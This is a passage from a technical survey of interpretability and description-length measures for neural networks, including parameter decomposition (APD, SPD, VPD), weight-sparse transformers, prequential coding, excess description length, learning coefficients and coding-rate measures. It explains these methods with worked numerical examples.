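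Σ (log₂ C + α × rank) bits,

where the sum covers only the components in use, and a component's rank is its total over all the layers.

This formula determines whether two pieces should form one component. With 1,024 components and α = 8, a rank-one component takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits to describe, and two take 36. Merged into one component of rank two, they take 10 + 16 = 26 bits, which saves 10 bits on inputs that use both pieces but adds 8 bits on inputs that use only one. Merging therefore saves bits overall if more than 44% of the inputs that use either piece use both. A larger α raises that threshold, so the choice of α partly determines how finely the network is divided. With α = 0, everything would merge into one component, the original network.

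Neither the rank nor the number of components in use is differentiable, so APD optimises substitutes for both. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the components with the largest effects, and trains them to reproduce the original output without the rest. A penalty on the components' singular values encourages low rank.

Faithfulness and minimality alone would allow a useless solution, with a separate component to produce the right output for each input and one more to make the sum match the original weights. Every input would need just one component, but the components would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about the network. Braun and colleagues therefore want the output to stay the same when any combination of unused components is wholly or partly removed. The lookup table fails this requirement because restoring a few of its unused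 components would ruin the output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains for this requirement directly. The method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take much less memory than APD's full-size components. A small network predicts each piece's importance g for the current input, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount and a piece with g = 1 stays unchanged. The result is trained to match the original output, with a penalty on g that favours making as many pieces as possible removable.

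Both teams tested their methods on the toy model of superposition. When only one feature is active, the network uses only that feature's column of W, so each column should be a separate component. The table shows how closely the components matched the columns in direction and in length, where 1 means an exact match.

| Toy model | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
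| 5 features, 2 neurons | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 neurons | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A description-length objective can recover one part per feature even when the features share neurons. APD's components were a little too short, and it needed careful tuning, particularly of the number of components to keep. SPD also passed a test for splitting, in which Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a layer that only copied the two neurons' values. SPD described this layer with two pieces, the minimum for a matrix of rank two, although it had 20 available. APD failed on this model.

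A harder toy model had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Both methods found 100 components in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each input. APD also found about 100 separate components in the weights leading out, which Braun and colleagues counted as a success. SPD instead found 50 pieces that were nearly always in use together, and so formed a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's decomposition was wrong and attributed the error to the number of components it had to keep. They had been unsure beforehand which decomposition was right, so even in a toy model it can be hard to tell whether a decomposition has succeeded.

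### A small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. It also adds a penalty that encourages each piece to be important for few inputs, because a single rank-one piece can otherwise combine unrelated functions.

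VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 weight matrices (not counting the embeddings). On average, 205 were important at each position in a text. The next table gives the model's prediction loss when different pieces are in place. The last column shows how much of the original training would have given the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
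|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important pieces by themselves therefore make up a working language model, but one with a substantial loss of ability.

Many of the pieces have understandable roles. One responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Two others work together to direct attention to recent words. They do so across several attention heads, the units that researchers usually study separately, and removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent words. Bushnaq and colleagues also asked a language model to pick out the odd example from a set of texts that activated the same piece. It did about as well as with transcoders,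 relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. (This was after they discarded importances below 0.1, which improved VPD's score considerably.)

VPD's clearest advantage was that it didn't split features. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This figure is lower because these runs counted pieces in use differently. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, however many they had. VPD also reconstructed the model's behaviour better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but that advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

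The adversary showed that VPD has a serious weakness, because some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they want considerably more than VPD has. They don't know how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole network.

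Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that VPD minimises the wrong description. It looks for a short list of the weights in use, but interpreters want a short account of the computation, including how the pieces interact at a nonlinearity. Rank and frequency of use are proxies for the simplicity of that computation, and the researchers have no general measure to replace them.

Another obstacle is the compute needed to decompose a whole model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that handle chosen inputs, and leave everything else to one large component. They took a four-block language model and extracted a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language used to style web pages.

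### Training with few weights

Researchers can also constrain a network to be simple during training, rather than search for simple parts in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues also limited activations so that about a quarter were non-zero.

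They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when all other parts were fixed at their average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Some reduction is unsurprising because training limits the number of weights and the score counts the weights in a circuit. Whether people can understand the circuits is therefore more informative.

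The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in the whole network, including the 9 that the task uses.

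Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a small circuit. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Some nodes also had other roles in text unrelated to the task.

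For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both circuit size and prediction by making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. They have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and they expect that these models will probably never match the most capable ones.

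The larger models are more complex than their number of non-zero weights suggests, because a description also has to specify where those weights are. This takes about 4.7 bits per non-zero weight if one weight in ten is non-zero, and about 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is. If each value takes another 8 bits, a model with 100 times as many positions but the same number of non-zero weights has a description about 50% longer. Some of the improvement from larger models therefore comes from allowing a longer description. Counting non-zero weights misses this extra length, just as L₀ omits the bits needed to specify which latents are active.

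Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with linear maps to translate between their activations, hoping to explain models that already exist. Those results are preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

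## How is the description length of codes and weights estimated?

Counts of active latents or non-zero weights leave out part of the description, but the length of the shortest full description can't be computed in general. Researchers instead estimate it by assuming that the description has a particular form, or by training a network and adding up the bits it needs during training.

### A language inside the code

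Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, take the first route for codes. Let Z be a table of a network's code, with one row per input. They assume that the shortest program for printing Z first writes a "sentence" for each row, in symbols it has invented for the purpose, and then translates the sentences into numbers. The length of this program has four parts:

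K(Z) = min [ K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f) ].

Here p is the language, a probability distribution over sentences, and W is the list of sentences. The function f maps each sentence to a row of numbers, and the last term covers the corrections for f's errors. The minimum is over all choices of p, W and f together.

Elmoznino and colleagues then define the compositionality of the code as

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = K(Z) / [ K(f) + K(Z|W, f) ].

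The ratio is high when the code can express a lot, but a simple map turns the sentences into the code with few corrections.

Suppose discs have ten equally likely positions, ten sizes and ten hues, and a code has 12 units with 8 bits each. A three-word sentence takes 9.97 bits, so the sentences for 10,000 pictures take 99,658 bits. The table compares three codes. It leaves out the language and the fixed parts of the program, and assumes there are no errors to correct.

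| How the words determine the 12 units | Bits for the map f | C |
|---|---|---|
| Each word sets four units of its own | 30 × 4 × 8 = 960 | 105 |
| Each word adds its own vector to all 12 units | 30 × 12 × 8 = 2,880 | 36 |
| Each whole sentence has an unrelated vector | 1,000 × 12 × 8 = 96,000 | 2 |

The first code is disentangled, which Elmoznino and colleagues treat as an extreme case of compositionality. The second is thoroughly entangled but still far more compositional than the third. A 45-degree rotation of the first code would lose even less compositionality. If a program for the rotation takes 50 bits, C falls only to about 100. So a compositional code needs simple rules for combining its parts, but the parts can share units. The rules can also be hierarchical, like a grammar, and a word's effect can depend on its neighbours.

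The definition is also stricter than disentanglement in one way. Its sentences consist of discrete symbols, so a smooth, continuous code needs many corrections and scores low, even if it has one unit for position and another for size. The ten-value units of Hsu and colleagues would fit the definition better. The words are whatever symbols compress the code best, so they may not stand for the true factors.

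Awkwardly, the score keeps rising as pictures are added if f makes no errors, because the number of sentences grows while f stays the same size. With 20,000 pictures, the first code's score would rise from 105 to 209. If every picture needs some correction, the score levels off.

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested the definition on artificial codes generated by their own programs, so they could calculate every term. Compositionality rose with sentence length and peaked at an intermediate vocabulary size. It fell when groups of neighbouring words, rather than single words, determined the numbers in a representation, and when a grammar had more rules. A common alternative, topological similarity, measures how well distances between sentences match distances between their representations. Contrary to expectation, it fell as sentences got longer. These tests show that the definition gives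 sensible results, but not that it can be estimated for a real network.

To find W, Elmoznino and colleagues suggest training an autoencoder with a code of discrete symbols, along with a model that predicts those symbols. They didn't build this system, and they warn that its results might be sensitive to the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data. Their experiments beyond the artificial codes use existing sentences as W, so they don't have to search for it.

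In one of these experiments, two networks had to invent a language for describing objects to each other. With ordinary training, C was 1, its lowest possible value, so the relation between sentences and objects was arbitrary. C was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and trained them on the previous generation's sentences, which favours languages that are easy to learn.

They also compared image captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese, using a multilingual network's sentence vectors as the meanings. All five languages scored similarly, with Japanese slightly ahead. This is weak evidence about the languages themselves because the captions were machine translations from English, a single network supplied all the meanings, and the comparison assumes that the languages are equally expressive.

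### Adding up the surprise

Elmoznino and colleagues measured K(Z|W) in these experiments using prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding. This method gives the length of a message that conveys both the data and a trained network without listing the network's weights.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of pictures that they both have. They start with identical untrained networks and agree on every detail of the training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the probabilities that the network currently gives, which takes −log₂ of the probability of the correct label. Bob decodes it, both of them train on it, and Alice goes on to the next label. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can produce the same trained network as Alice. The total length is

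L = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 labels.

Retraining after every label would be very slow, so researchers usually send the labels in blocks. Suppose there are 400 yes-or-no labels:

| Labels | Network trained on | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Nothing | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | The first 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 201 to 400 | The first 200 | 0.2 | 40 |

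The message takes 190 bits. If the final network needs 0.2 bits per label, someone who already had it could send all 400 labels in 80 bits. The other 110 bits are needed because the network is still learning as the labels are sent. This surplus is the area between the loss curve and its final level when loss is plotted against the number of labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) accordingly treats a simple model as one that a network learns quickly.

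The 110 bits can be read as an estimate of the final network's description length. Describing the labels and the network together should take about as many bits as describing the network and then using it to describe the labels, so subtracting the bits for the labels leaves the bits for the network. Finzi and colleagues (2026) use this subtraction in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, but say that it isn't rigorous and gives only a crude estimate. One problem is that a badly chosen learning rate slows learning and increases the surplus, even if the network ends up computing the same function.

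*PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for programs that generate useful training data for language models, and it measures each program's surplus with a small network of 0.69 million weights. This crude estimate distinguished broad types of data better than it ranked similar programs. Programs written by language models had a higher average surplus than hand-written ones. But in two of the three searches aimed at one body of text, an earlier program had a larger surplus than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions.

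### Probing with a code length

The best-known use of prequential coding in interpretability is to improve probes. We can't tell from a probe's high accuracy alone whether the representation makes a property easy to find or the probe learned the task from a large number of labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) therefore measures how many bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels when both have the representations. If two probes both end up at 95% accuracy, but one reaches that level after 100 labels and the other after 10,000, the first gives a much shorter message.

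The formula is the one above, except that the first block takes a fixed t₁ log₂ C bits, where t₁ is the number of labels in the block and C is the number of classes. The length is fixed because the probe hasn't learned anything yet. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses this version and interprets the total as the effort required to reach a given accuracy.

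This method can't distinguish position and size from their 45-degree mixtures if the probe is linear, starts with all its weights at zero and learns by ordinary gradient descent. Rotating the code rotates the probe's weights at every step, so the predictions and the number of bits stay the same. Voita and Titov's second version describes the probe explicitly and uses a prior that favours removing its neurons. Such a prior could in principle favour a code with one unit per factor.

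### Which final loss to subtract

The 110 bits depend on what one subtracts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new examples:

EDL = L − n × (test loss per label),

where n is the number of training labels. Training may go on for many passes through the data, but L counts only the first pass, when each label is still new. An older quantity, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve. That loss is usually unknown, while the test loss is easy to measure. The excess description length (EDL) is never larger than the older surplus, and the two agree if training finds the best network.

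Donoway and colleagues proved that the average EDL can't be negative if no training step makes the network worse on new data, on average. It can become negative if training continues so long that the network overfits.

EDL measures only information that helps to predict new data, so it leaves out memorised labels, even though they take up plenty of room in the weights. If 400 labels come from coin tosses, encoding them takes about 400 bits, since no network can predict them. A large network can memorise them all, but it still needs at least 1 bit for each new label, so the EDL is about zero or below.

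EDL also measures only what training added, so a low EDL doesn't show that a network is simple. Donoway and colleagues want to know whether fine-tuning a language model teaches it something new or brings out an ability it already had. If the model already had the ability, it may need only a few examples, and its EDL will then be small even if the computation behind the ability is complex.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's loss on the training labels instead, and call the result the regret. Suppose the network in the earlier example ends with a training loss of 0.05 bits per label and a test loss of 0.2. The EDL is still 110 bits, but the regret is 190 − 20 = 170 bits. For the memorised coin tosses, the regret is about 400 bits.

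In October 2026 they proved a condition under which the regret bounds the description length of the weights. Let X be the inputs, Y the labels and θ the trained weights. Then, on average,

regret ≥ H(θ|X) − H(θ|X, Y) + (a term that is never negative).

The first entropy measures how much the trained weights vary across possible labels for the same inputs. The second measures how much they vary because of randomness in training, and is zero if training is deterministic. In that case, if the weights could end in any of 1,024 equally likely settings, depending on the labels, the average regret is at least 10 bits. The last term measures how far the predictions made during training were from the true probabilities, so a model that learns slowly has more regret than its weights can account for.

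The condition is that the trained network must give the actual labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who saw only the inputs and the weights and tried to infer the training labels. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when a network fits its training data well and many sets of labels would have led to the same weights. The condition fails if the network underfits. It can also fail if the network memorises the labels so thoroughly that they can be recovered from its weights, so the coin-toss example may not satisfy it. There is no practical way to check the condition directly for a deep network.

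They checked whether the regret predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and amounts of regularisation, and sent the labels in 40 blocks of increasing size. The correlation between the regret and the gap in loss was 0.92, compared with only 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the weights. Results for 99 networks on CIFAR-100 were similar, except for three networks with negative regret. These had underfitted badly, with training accuracies below 25%, so the theorem didn't apply to them.

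The "description length" in this theorem depends on a code that gives short descriptions to the weight settings that the training procedure often produces. Nobody could write this code down for a real network. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the description length, so a network with a large regret may still have a short description.

### Bits in the weights

One can also try to describe the weights directly, as Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp did in 1993 with a variational code. This code treats each weight as a noisy value, and its description length is calculated in the same way as for a unit of a variational autoencoder's code. With a standard normal prior, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.8 bits. If the network works equally well with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight takes 0.6 bits. Flat minimum search, the method behind LOCOCODE, also saves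 bits by allowing weights to be less precise.

These codes are often much longer than necessary. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier compared the two methods in 2018 and found that prequential codes were much shorter and agreed better with how well networks generalised, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

Compressing the file that contains the weights is simpler still, but it gives poor results because most of the file is noise. Weights start out random, training adds more randomness, and no compressor can shorten random digits. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore discard detail that the network doesn't use. They look for the simplest weights θ̂ that satisfy

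|Loss(θ) − Loss(θ̂)| < ε,

where θ stands for the original weights and ε is a chosen tolerance. They compress θ̂ and use the size of the result as an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity. The bounds were 30 to 40 times tighter than those from simpler compression methods.

Grokking is a good test for such a measure. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and gets new ones wrong, then much later begins to answer new ones correctly. DeMoss and colleagues studied networks that grokked arithmetic tasks such as modular multiplication, and found that complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Without regularisation, the networks never generalised and their complexity stayed high. A larger tolerance gave lower estimates, but the rise and fall appeared at every tolerance the researchers tried.

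DeMoss and colleagues also explain why weight decay may not be enough to make a network simple. A weight between 0 and 8 whose value matters to the nearest 0.01 can hold log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6 bits. If weight decay halves that range, it removes only one bit. If noise added during training makes differences smaller than 0.5 irrelevant, the original weight can hold only log₂ 16 = 4 bits. They therefore add noise to the weights, an idea they trace to Hinton and van Camp, along with a penalty that favours weight matrices with few effective dimensions.

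Although complexity falls during grokking, *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) finds that networks that learn steadily can be more compressible than networks that grok. In one set of runs on modular addition, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. That test removes small weights instead of measuring the size of a compressed file, so its result may not be directly comparable to the fall in complexity.

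### How quickly the good region shrinks

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use the idea that a network is simple if many nearby settings of its weights work equally well. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss rises as w². The settings with an excess loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so the width of this range is proportional to ε^½. If the loss rises as w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^¼, which shrinks more slowly as ε gets smaller. For networks with many weights, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

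With n data points, the weights are worth specifying precisely enough to bring the excess loss per point down to about 1/n, which takes about λ log₂ n bits. For a million data points, this is about 10 bits in the w² example and 5 in the w⁴ example. Each additional weight of the w² kind adds ½ to λ, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing. The ½ per weight agrees with the penalty of ½ log₂ n bits for a coin of unknown bias, which has one parameter.

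Urdshals and colleagues proved that a two-part code exists whose excess length is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the region. The comparison is with a code that uses the true distribution of the data. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly that distribution.

Sharpness has less influence here than in flat minimum search. If the loss rises as 100w² instead of w², the range is ten times narrower for every ε, but λ is still ½. The narrower range adds about 3.3 bits, and this amount doesn't grow with n. Rescaling a weight also leaves λ unchanged, which avoids one of the problems with comparing the flatness of different networks. With limited data, though, the terms that λ leaves out may still be large.

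Nobody knows the true value of λ for a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues estimated it locally, around the weights that training had found. They compared this local learning coefficient with how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by more than a set amount, at many points during the training of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher coefficients were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. Because the two measurements are so different, their agreement is good evidence that both reflect a real property of the models.

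### Looking up blocks of weights

In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights themselves. Their method, QuBD, rounds each weight to a whole number, typically of 8 bits, then puts the first bits of all the weights in one grid, the second bits in another, and so on. It cuts each grid into 4-by-4-bit blocks and looks up every block in a table.

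The table comes from running huge numbers of very small programs. A block that many of them print has a high probability P of appearing by chance, and its complexity is about −log₂ P. For each grid, QuBD adds up

Σ (complexity of the block + log₂ of the number of times it occurs)

over the different blocks, and then adds the grids together. To make the result easier to interpret, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues divide it by the score for random weights.

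In all 100 trained image models, the grid of first bits was simpler than random, but the grids of the last bits were not. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, more training data led to higher accuracy and lower complexity, and complexity rose again when a network began to overfit. This connection with learning didn't appear when complexity was measured with gzip, a popular compressor. In a grokking experiment, complexity stayed high until the network generalised, then kept falling. This agrees with the later part of the curve that DeMoss and colleagues found.

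The QuBD score isn't the length of a real description, because it records how often each block occurs but not where. A 4 by 4 block has 65,536 possible patterns, and by the formula in the paper, a random grid contains about 95% of them once there are roughly 3 million weights. After that, more weights mostly increase the counts. A random grid of 100 million bits needs a description of about 100 million bits. Each pattern occurs in it about 95 times, and even if every pattern had a complexity of 50 bits, the score would be only 3.7 million bits.

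Bakhtiarifard and colleagues recognise that the table fills up this way, but argue that the remaining difference between simple and complex weights is still informative. They also assume that the grids are independent. If they aren't, information shared by several grids is counted more than once. An April 2026 version of the paper claimed that QuBD is always closer to the true complexity than methods that keep one bit per weight. The later version replaces this with a weaker claim about an upper bound on the error when the grids are independent.

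### Weight decay as a limit on program length

For some networks, the ordinary size of the weights is already a measure of Kolmogorov complexity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved this for looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again and can therefore run any program. Every weight has to be a multiple of a fixed step δ. For a function f that such a network can compute,

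min Σ |θᵢ/δ|^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the minimum is over all networks that compute f, and p = 2 gives the penalty used in weight decay. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing these weights. Each contributes at least 1 to the sum, and with N of them, specifying each one's position takes about log₂ N bits. The other half turns a program into a network by storing its bits in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large matrix. In the limit, nearly all of that matrix's non-zero weights can have the smallest allowed size. By this formula, a program of about a million bits (2²⁰) needs roughly 52,000 non-zero weights, so each one holds about 20 bits.

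This gives Dong and Zhou's proposal surprisingly strong support, because it means a standard, easily computed penalty can favour short programs. But the theorem covers only the best possible network, and training may find a different one. Musat also shows that choosing weights independently at random doesn't reproduce the preference for short programs, because in the limit of very large networks, such weights either almost never have a small norm or almost always produce a network with no output. DeMoss and colleagues' concern about fine detail in the weights still applies to networks without a fixed step size.

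The theorem can't settle the choice between position and size and their mixtures either, because a 45-degree rotation hardly changes K.

What weight decay favours also depends on the architecture. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied a loop-free network with discrete weights. Its smallest weight norm corresponds to the shortest formula made of "and" conditions joined by "or", such as "(large and red) or (small and green)". Weight decay penalised the length of this formula and improved generalisation. But some functions that short programs can compute need very long formulas of this type. A loop of a few lines can check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but the formula for a ten-bit string needs 512 conditions.

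### An ideal objective and a search that failed

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask whether a training objective for transformers could have a guarantee like the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. They start with a two-part code, in which a prior determines how many bits each setting of the weights takes. A poorly chosen prior can give a simple function a long code. A universal code avoids this because, for any data, its minimum total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant number of bits that doesn't depend on the data.

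No finite transformer can be universal, because its layers and memory are limited. Shaw and colleagues proved that some families of objectives approach the ideal as these limits grow. In their construction, most of the weights form an interpreter, and the program is stored in extra tokens placed before the input. Under the prior, each bit of the program adds one bit to the description length.

That prior would be hard to use with gradient descent, so they also constructed a differentiable objective with the same guarantee. The objective is a variational code in which groups of weights share a prior with several peaks. A weight takes few bits to encode if it lies close to one of the peaks, which encourages the network to use few distinct values. The layers all use the same weights, so a longer computation doesn't require a longer description.

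They tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Ordinary transformers can learn parity for the string lengths in their training data but tend to fail on longer strings. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, and started one of the runs from it.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, longer strings |
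|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favors the correct, hand-built solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter. But training from random weights didn't find this solution, and the resulting network did little better than an ordinary one on longer strings. Comparing it with the hand-built solution suggests that the failure came from the training rather than the objective.

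To find out what went wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller, two-layer network to copy its input. Training from random weights again failed to find a short description. The prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, whereas the hand-built solution had several narrow ones. Without narrow peaks, there is no small set of weight values that take few bits to encode. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that prevent this collapse, or for objectives that are easier to optimise and have the same guarantee.

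## How are nonlinearity, dimension and difficulty of extraction measured?

Estimating a full description length is slow, and the result depends on the coding scheme. Researchers therefore often measure something narrower, such as how much space a network's codes take up, how often its units switch on and off, or how hard it is to recover a factor from the code. But a measure can help select a disentangled code only if its value changes when 45-degree mixtures of position and size replace the separate factors, and the values of several popular measures don't change.

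### The volume of a code

The coding rate is roughly the number of bits needed to store one picture's code to within a distance ε. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook co-written by the computer scientist Yi Ma, derive it by covering the region that the codes occupy with balls of radius ε and numbering the balls. A larger region needs more balls, so each number takes more bits. Let Z be a table with one row for each of d units and one column for each of N pictures, and let every row have a mean of zero. The coding rate is then

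R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d/(Nε²)) ZZᵀ ),

where I is the identity matrix and the determinant, det, measures volume. The formula treats the codes as normally distributed, which is the worst case for given variances and covariances.

Suppose a disc's position and size are independent, with variances 1 and ¼, and ε is about 0.14, so d/ε² is 100. The matrix inside the determinant has 101 and 26 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the rate is ½ log₂ 2626 = 5.68 bits. For the 45-degree mixtures, both diagonal entries are 63.5 and both off-diagonal entries are 37.5, so the determinant is 63.5² − 37.5², which is again 2626. Every rotation gives the same determinant, because the determinant depends only on the variances along the principal components, which rotation doesn't change.

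Stored separately, ignoring their covariance, the two mixtures would together take 5.99 bits. The extra 0.31 bits are their total correlation at this precision. That quantity could have distinguished the two codes, but the determinant removes it.

Buchanan and colleagues don't simply minimise the coding rate. They train networks to make the rate for all the codes together high and the rate within each class low, by maximising

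ΔR = R(Z) − Σ_k (N_k/N) R(Z_k),

where Z_k holds the N_k codes of class k. The codes must have a fixed overall size, since a network could otherwise raise ΔR just by making every number larger. With enough units and a small enough ε, the best solution puts the classes in subspaces at right angles to each other. Within a class, the codes vary equally in every direction, except perhaps one. Equal variances leave even principal component analysis with no preferred axes, so this objective separates classes but not the factors that vary within them.

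Training this way makes a classifier more robust to wrong labels. When half the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, a network trained this way reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for one trained with the standard loss. Without the random labels, the two networks reached 94.0% and 93.9%.

The time to compute the determinant grows with the cube of the number of units or the number of pictures, whichever is smaller. This is manageable for most layers when there are a few classes. Without labels, Buchanan and colleagues treat the altered copies of each picture as a separate class, which requires one determinant per picture. For large datasets, they replace these determinants with a simple measure of how similar the copies' codes are.

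The choice of ε can matter as much as the formula. One clustering algorithm starts with every data point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that saves the most bits. On 358 noisy points from two lines and a plane, it found the correct three clusters when ε was close to the noise level. With a much smaller ε, every point stays in its own cluster, and with a much larger ε, all the points merge into one.

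### Switching and effective dimension

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, proposed two measures. The first is the entropy of a layer's pattern of open and closed gates, which Ren and colleagues later used as their measure of complexity. Janik and Witaszczyk reasoned that a single linear map can replace any chain of linear maps, so only the switching of gates should count as complex. Older measures count the regions of input space in which a network is linear, and each region corresponds to one pattern of gates across the whole network. The entropy also accounts for how often inputs fall into each region. They estimated it with a standard machine-learning classifier.

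A layer whose gates are always open has zero entropy, however varied its codes are. The second measure, effective dimension, covers this case. Let rᵢ be the share of the total variance along principal component i. Then

effective dimension = exp( −Σ rᵢ ln rᵢ ).

If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is k. In the example above, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 1.65. The calculation takes little compute because it only requires the principal components, and it avoids the usual arbitrary threshold for how much variance is enough.

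The next table applies these measures to the same position and size, now assumed to be normally distributed, with gates that switch at the average value.

| Measure | Position and size apart | 45-degree mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rate, bits | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| Effective dimension | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Gate entropy, bits | 2.00 | 1.88 |

The mixed code has lower gate entropy, so minimising gate entropy would wrongly select it. The mixtures have a correlation of 0.6, so their gates agree about 70% of the time, which lowers the entropy. With equal variances, the mixtures would be independent and both codes would have a gate entropy of 2 bits.

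Janik and Witaszczyk measured gate entropy and effective dimension in ResNet-56 networks trained on datasets that ranged from coloured handwritten digits to the photographs of CIFAR-100. In the last block of layers, both measures were generally higher for harder datasets. Cutting the pictures into pieces and rearranging the pieces raised both further. Networks that had memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 were at the top of the range, and networks that had failed to memorise them were at the bottom. Both measures track difficulty this well even though neither uses the labels.

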